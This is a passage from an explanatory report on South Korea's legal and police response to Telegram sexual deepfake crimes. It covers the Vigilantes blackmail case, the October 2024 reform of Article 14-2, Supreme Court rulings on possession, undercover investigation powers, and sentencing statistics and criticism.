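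Investigators needed user data more than removals, because removing a video does not reveal who posted it. Seoul police received crime-related data from Telegram for the first time on 24 September 2024, and the National Police Agency has received official replies since about October, according to 한국법률일보 (2025), a legal news site. Police credited their own persistence, including the inquiry, but the Korean inquiry was probably not the main reason for the change, because Telegram's new policy applied worldwide. Its founder, Pavel Durov, announced on 23 September that the company would give authorities the IP addresses and phone numbers of rule-breaking users in response to valid legal requests. He had been under investigation in France since his arrest there in August.

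Police have not said whether they requested data on the military rooms. The best-known room had been gone for about a month when Telegram began answering police requests for data, and the company may not have kept records that would identify the room's members.

### The Vigilantes case

The first data went to detectives investigating a gang that called itself the Vigilantes (자경단). On 23 January 2025 Seoul police announced that they had caught 14 members, including the leader, a 33-year-old man known as "Pastor". Police counted 234 victims since May 2020, 159 of them minors, compared with 73 victims in the Doctor's Room, part of the Nth Room case.

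The leader looked for men who wanted sexual deepfakes of women they knew, and for women who had expressed sexual curiosity online. He offered to help them, moved the conversation to Telegram and obtained their personal details. Then he threatened to publish what he had or to report them to the police. Victims who agreed to work for him could rise through the ranks by carrying out his orders, which included finding new victims. Police also accused him of raping ten girls.

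Separately, police identified 73 people suspected of making sexual deepfakes of acquaintances and giving them to the gang to enter a humiliation room. They had caught 40 and were still looking for the other 33. As in the military room, each newcomer handed a stranger proof of his own wrongdoing. The Vigilantes' leader used that kind of proof for blackmail. The operator of the military room could have done the same, but there is no evidence that he did.

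Telegram's cooperation may have helped police catch the leader, but it is unclear how much. Police opened the investigation in December 2023 and worked for nine months without any data from the company. They arrested the leader on 15 January 2025, less than four months after Telegram first replied. But they had also carried out about 200 searches and seizures under warrant, worked with foreign agencies and combined 60 cases from around the country, and 한국법률일보 does not report which evidence led them to his home. At least one of the 73 suspects was already in custody in April 2023, so police could sometimes identify people without Telegram's help.

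The Seoul Central District Court sentenced the leader to life in prison in November 2025.

### The reform of September 2024

On 29 August 2024, the government and the ruling party agreed to raise the maximum sentence for making and distributing sexual deepfakes from five years to seven, according to Lionel Lim's *South Korea will increase criminal penalties for sexual deepfakes* (2024). The bill that the National Assembly passed on 26 September went much further than this first proposal. The Cabinet approved its promulgation on 10 October, according to Asia Business Daily's *In Just One Year, 400 Million Won*, and it took effect on 16 October as Act No. 20459.

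| Conduct under Article 14-2 | In August 2024 | Since 16 October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Making a sexual deepfake (paragraph 1) | Up to 5 years or 50 million won, only if the maker intended to distribute it | Up to 7 years or 50 million won, whatever the purpose |
| Distributing one (paragraph 2) | Up to 5 years or 50 million won | Up to 7 years or 50 million won |
| Distributing one online for profit (paragraph 3) | Up to 7 years | At least 3 years |
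| Possessing, buying, storing or viewing one (paragraph 4) | No offence | Up to 3 years or 30 million won |
| Habitual offending (now paragraph 5) | Penalty increased by up to half | Penalty increased by up to half |

The law firm Daeryun Law describes the new penalty for making an image, and when the bill passed, the Taiwanese technology site KOCPC reported the penalty for possession.

Removing the requirement that the defendant intended to distribute the image made prosecution much easier. Han Min-kyung, whose study Baek and Park summarise, examined 124 trial rulings that considered Article 14-2. The verdict often depended on this intent, and judges tended to interpret the requirement strictly.

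Since the reform, a man who orders a deepfake image and receives it commits the offence of possession. Supplying a photo or ordering an image is still not a separate offence, so if he only supplies the photo and never opens the result, prosecutors still have to treat him as an instigator or accomplice.

Article 13 of the same Act may also apply to the abusive message that the military room required. It punishes anyone who, to arouse or satisfy sexual desire, sends a person words or pictures that cause sexual shame or disgust. The maximum penalty is two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won. The article was already in force in August 2024, but it would not cover an insulting message that was not sexual.

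### A member who kept an image to himself

A soldier who made a sexual deepfake of a colleague on 20 August 2024 and saved it on his phone would have committed no offence under Article 14-2 if he did not intend to distribute it. Keeping the image was also legal then, and the reform would not have affected him if he deleted it before 16 October. If he made the same image after that date, he could go to prison for up to seven years, even if he did not intend to share it.

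It was unclear whether the ban on possession covered a man who made an image in August 2024, before the ban took effect, and still had it in December. The Supreme Court of Korea (2026) settled this question on 30 April 2026, in a case unrelated to the military rooms. The defendant had saved 195 sexual deepfakes on his phone between May 2019 and December 2020, including one he made from a photo of a woman in his university department. Investigators seized them on 16 December 2024, two months after possession became a crime.

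An appeal court had acquitted him of possessing these images. It reasoned that he had started keeping them when it was legal, and that prosecutors had not proved any new act since the reform to maintain or strengthen his control over them. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning because possession is a continuing offence, which lasts from when a person knowingly starts to keep an image until he no longer controls it. The defendant could therefore be guilty for the two months after 16 October 2024, though not for the years before, even if he had only left the files where they were. The court sent the case back for a new decision.

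The soldier in the example could therefore face up to three years in prison for keeping the image after 16 October, but could not be punished under Article 14-2 for making it. The ruling also applies to anyone from the military rooms who saved other members' images and kept them. It does not cover those who only looked at images in the room, because the room disappeared about seven weeks before viewing became a crime.

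### Undercover investigation

In August 2024 police could not use their undercover powers against the military rooms, because those powers covered only digital sex crimes against minors and the women soldiers were adults. Daum News describes two undercover methods. Officers could collect evidence without revealing who they were if a senior investigator at a higher-level police office approved it in advance. They could also pose as buyers or sellers if a prosecutor applied for permission and a court granted it.

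Police had conducted 515 undercover investigations since September 2021 and arrested 1,415 people, 495 of them in the 118 investigations in which officers used a false identity. These totals probably include digital sex crimes against minors other than deepfakes, although Daum News presents them all as deepfake cases.

The Assembly extended undercover work to cases with adult victims in a second round of changes, which Kim dates to 14 November 2024 in *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection*. The new powers took effect on 4 June 2025. An earlier change let police hide their identity in cases involving minors and seek approval afterwards, which helps when a room may close within hours.

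Even with these powers, an officer would have to get past an entry test like the military room's, perhaps with help from an informant who was already a member.

### Reports, arrests and sentences

Reports of sexual deepfakes rose from 180 in 2023 to 964 in 2024, according to Baek and Park. Most of the increase followed the media coverage. Police had received 297 reports by the end of July and 812 by 25 September, so more than half of the year's total arrived in those eight weeks. Many of these reports probably concerned older images that women had only just discovered, or had not thought worth reporting before.

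Star News Korea (2024) compared the 812 cases with 168 in 2023 and described a fivefold increase. However, the 812 cases are reports, while the 168 are recorded offences, of which there were 550 in 2024. Reports had risen about 4.5-fold by the date of the 812 figure, and recorded offences rose about threefold over the full year.

Police had caught 387 suspects by late September 2024, including 324 teenagers (84%). Over a seven-month crackdown that ended in March 2025, they arrested 963 people, including 669 teenagers (69%). In May 2025 they arrested a high school student and charged 23 other people over Telegram deepfakes of celebrities and ordinary women, according to OECD's *Teenagers Arrested for Deepfake Sexual Abuse on Telegram* (2025).

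Women who expected nothing to come of a complaint had some reason to think so. In 2023, when the arrest rate was 48%, police suspended 38% of their investigations under Article 14-2, compared with 11% for digital sex crimes as a whole.

Baek and Park also bring together three sets of sentencing figures:

| Source of the figures | Cases | Prison | Suspended prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of lawmaker Kim Nam-hee | 87 people, June 2020 to June 2024 | 28% | 39% |
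| Han Min-kyung (2024) | 129 defendants | 22% | 49% |
| Cho Hye-min (2025) | 152 trial rulings | 43% | 47% |

Cho's figure could be higher because courts had become stricter, but she also included offenders sentenced under other laws, some of which have heavier penalties. Judges often reduced sentences because the defendant was sorry or had no criminal record, according to AP. This continued after the scandal. In January 2025 a court in Cheonan gave a 20-year-old man a three-year sentence, suspended for five years, for making sexual deepfakes of girls from lower years at his school, Asia Business Daily's *A Man in His 20s Created Fake Obscene Videos* reported.

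The Supreme Court has also limited the use of the much harsher law on child sexual exploitation material, which sets a minimum sentence of five years for making it. On 14 August 2025, it ruled that a minor does not "appear" in a composite merely because the image uses her face (Supreme Court of Korea, 2025). The law can still apply if the picture depicts a recognisable minor in a sexual act. The composites in this case did not meet that test, so the defendant's conviction under Article 14-2 stood. The ruling probably affects more cases than any court decision about soldiers, because most suspects and many of their victims are teenagers.

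A ruling of 11 September 2026, reported by Park (2026) in *동료 여직원 얼굴 AI로 합성해 '연인처럼' SNS에…50대 구청 공무원 벌금형*, is closer to the military case. In November 2025, a 53-year-old official in Guro, a district of Seoul, downloaded a colleague's photo from the district office's staff directory, used AI to make pictures of them as a couple, and posted them on his social media profile four times. The Seoul Southern District Court fined him 5 million won under Article 14-2 and 1 million won for defamation. Prosecutors had asked for ten months in prison.

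He argued that the pictures could not cause sexual shame. The judge replied that an image can do so without showing nudity, for example when tight clothing reveals the shape of the body. She took his mental illness and clean record into account, but doubted his remorse. The case supports the Defence Ministry's decision to hide staff photos on the Onnara System.

### Criticism of the response

Women's groups argued from the start that heavier sentences would not address the cause. At a rally on 6 September 2024, Kim Yeo-jin, head of the Korea Cyber Sexual Violence Response Center, said the state relied on punishment and technology while ignoring structural sexism. In her speech, which the YWCA of Korea published, she pointed out that the Assembly had passed new laws after each earlier scandal but similar crimes had continued. She also objected to the legal test of "sexual desire or shame",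 which makes a woman's protection depend on how obscene the picture is. Another speaker, Kang Na-yeon, warned that attention to teenage offenders could distract from abuse among adults, including in the armed forces.

The government's plan of 6 November 2024 went beyond punishment. It promised more prevention classes, stronger duties for platforms and faster help with deleting images, and the Assembly gave local governments a legal role in that help. The Guro ruling weakens Kim's objection to the legal test, because the pictures in that case contained no nudity. But the government had proposed cutting the national deletion centre's 2025 budget despite its growing workload, and Baek and Park found that attention to the whole issue faded after the martial law crisis of December 2024. Kim was right that creating new offences was the easy part, but they were still necessary, and some victims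 wanted them. In a speech sent to the same rally, one of the women whose images were at issue in the 2017 case, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023, called for stronger punishment as well as a change in attitudes.

Undercover work raises concerns about privacy. Lee Chang-hyun, a law professor, told Daum News that the police should limit their methods and the scope of their operations to avoid violating people's rights. An officer in a humiliation room may see images of many women who do not know the images exist. Lee Keun-woo, another law professor, compared the work to patrolling a high-crime area and argued that waiting for victims to report is not enough. His argument is strong in the military case because the women who contacted the counselling office had learned of the images from other people. Court permission is a reasonable safeguard against officers who go too far, though it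 does little to protect the privacy of the women whose images they see.

Legal scholars have also asked whether the new offences go too far. Jeong Kyung-hwan, whose work Baek and Park summarise, argues that Article 14-2 should define more exactly which images it covers, so that it doesn't restrict legitimate creative work. He also wants clearer rules for dividing blame when several people take part. The Guro ruling lends some support to his call for a more exact definition, because tight clothing is a vague boundary for a crime that can lead to seven years in prison. However, the article applies only to images made or shared against a person's will, and the Supreme Court requires that someone accused of possession knew what he was keeping. That requirement should protect a person who receives a file without knowing what it contains.

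Article 14-2 is also too narrow in places. Baek and Park describe posts that put a woman's ordinary photo and personal details next to a sex video of someone else, so that viewers take her for the woman in the video. Prosecutors cannot use the article against these posts because nobody has altered a picture of her.
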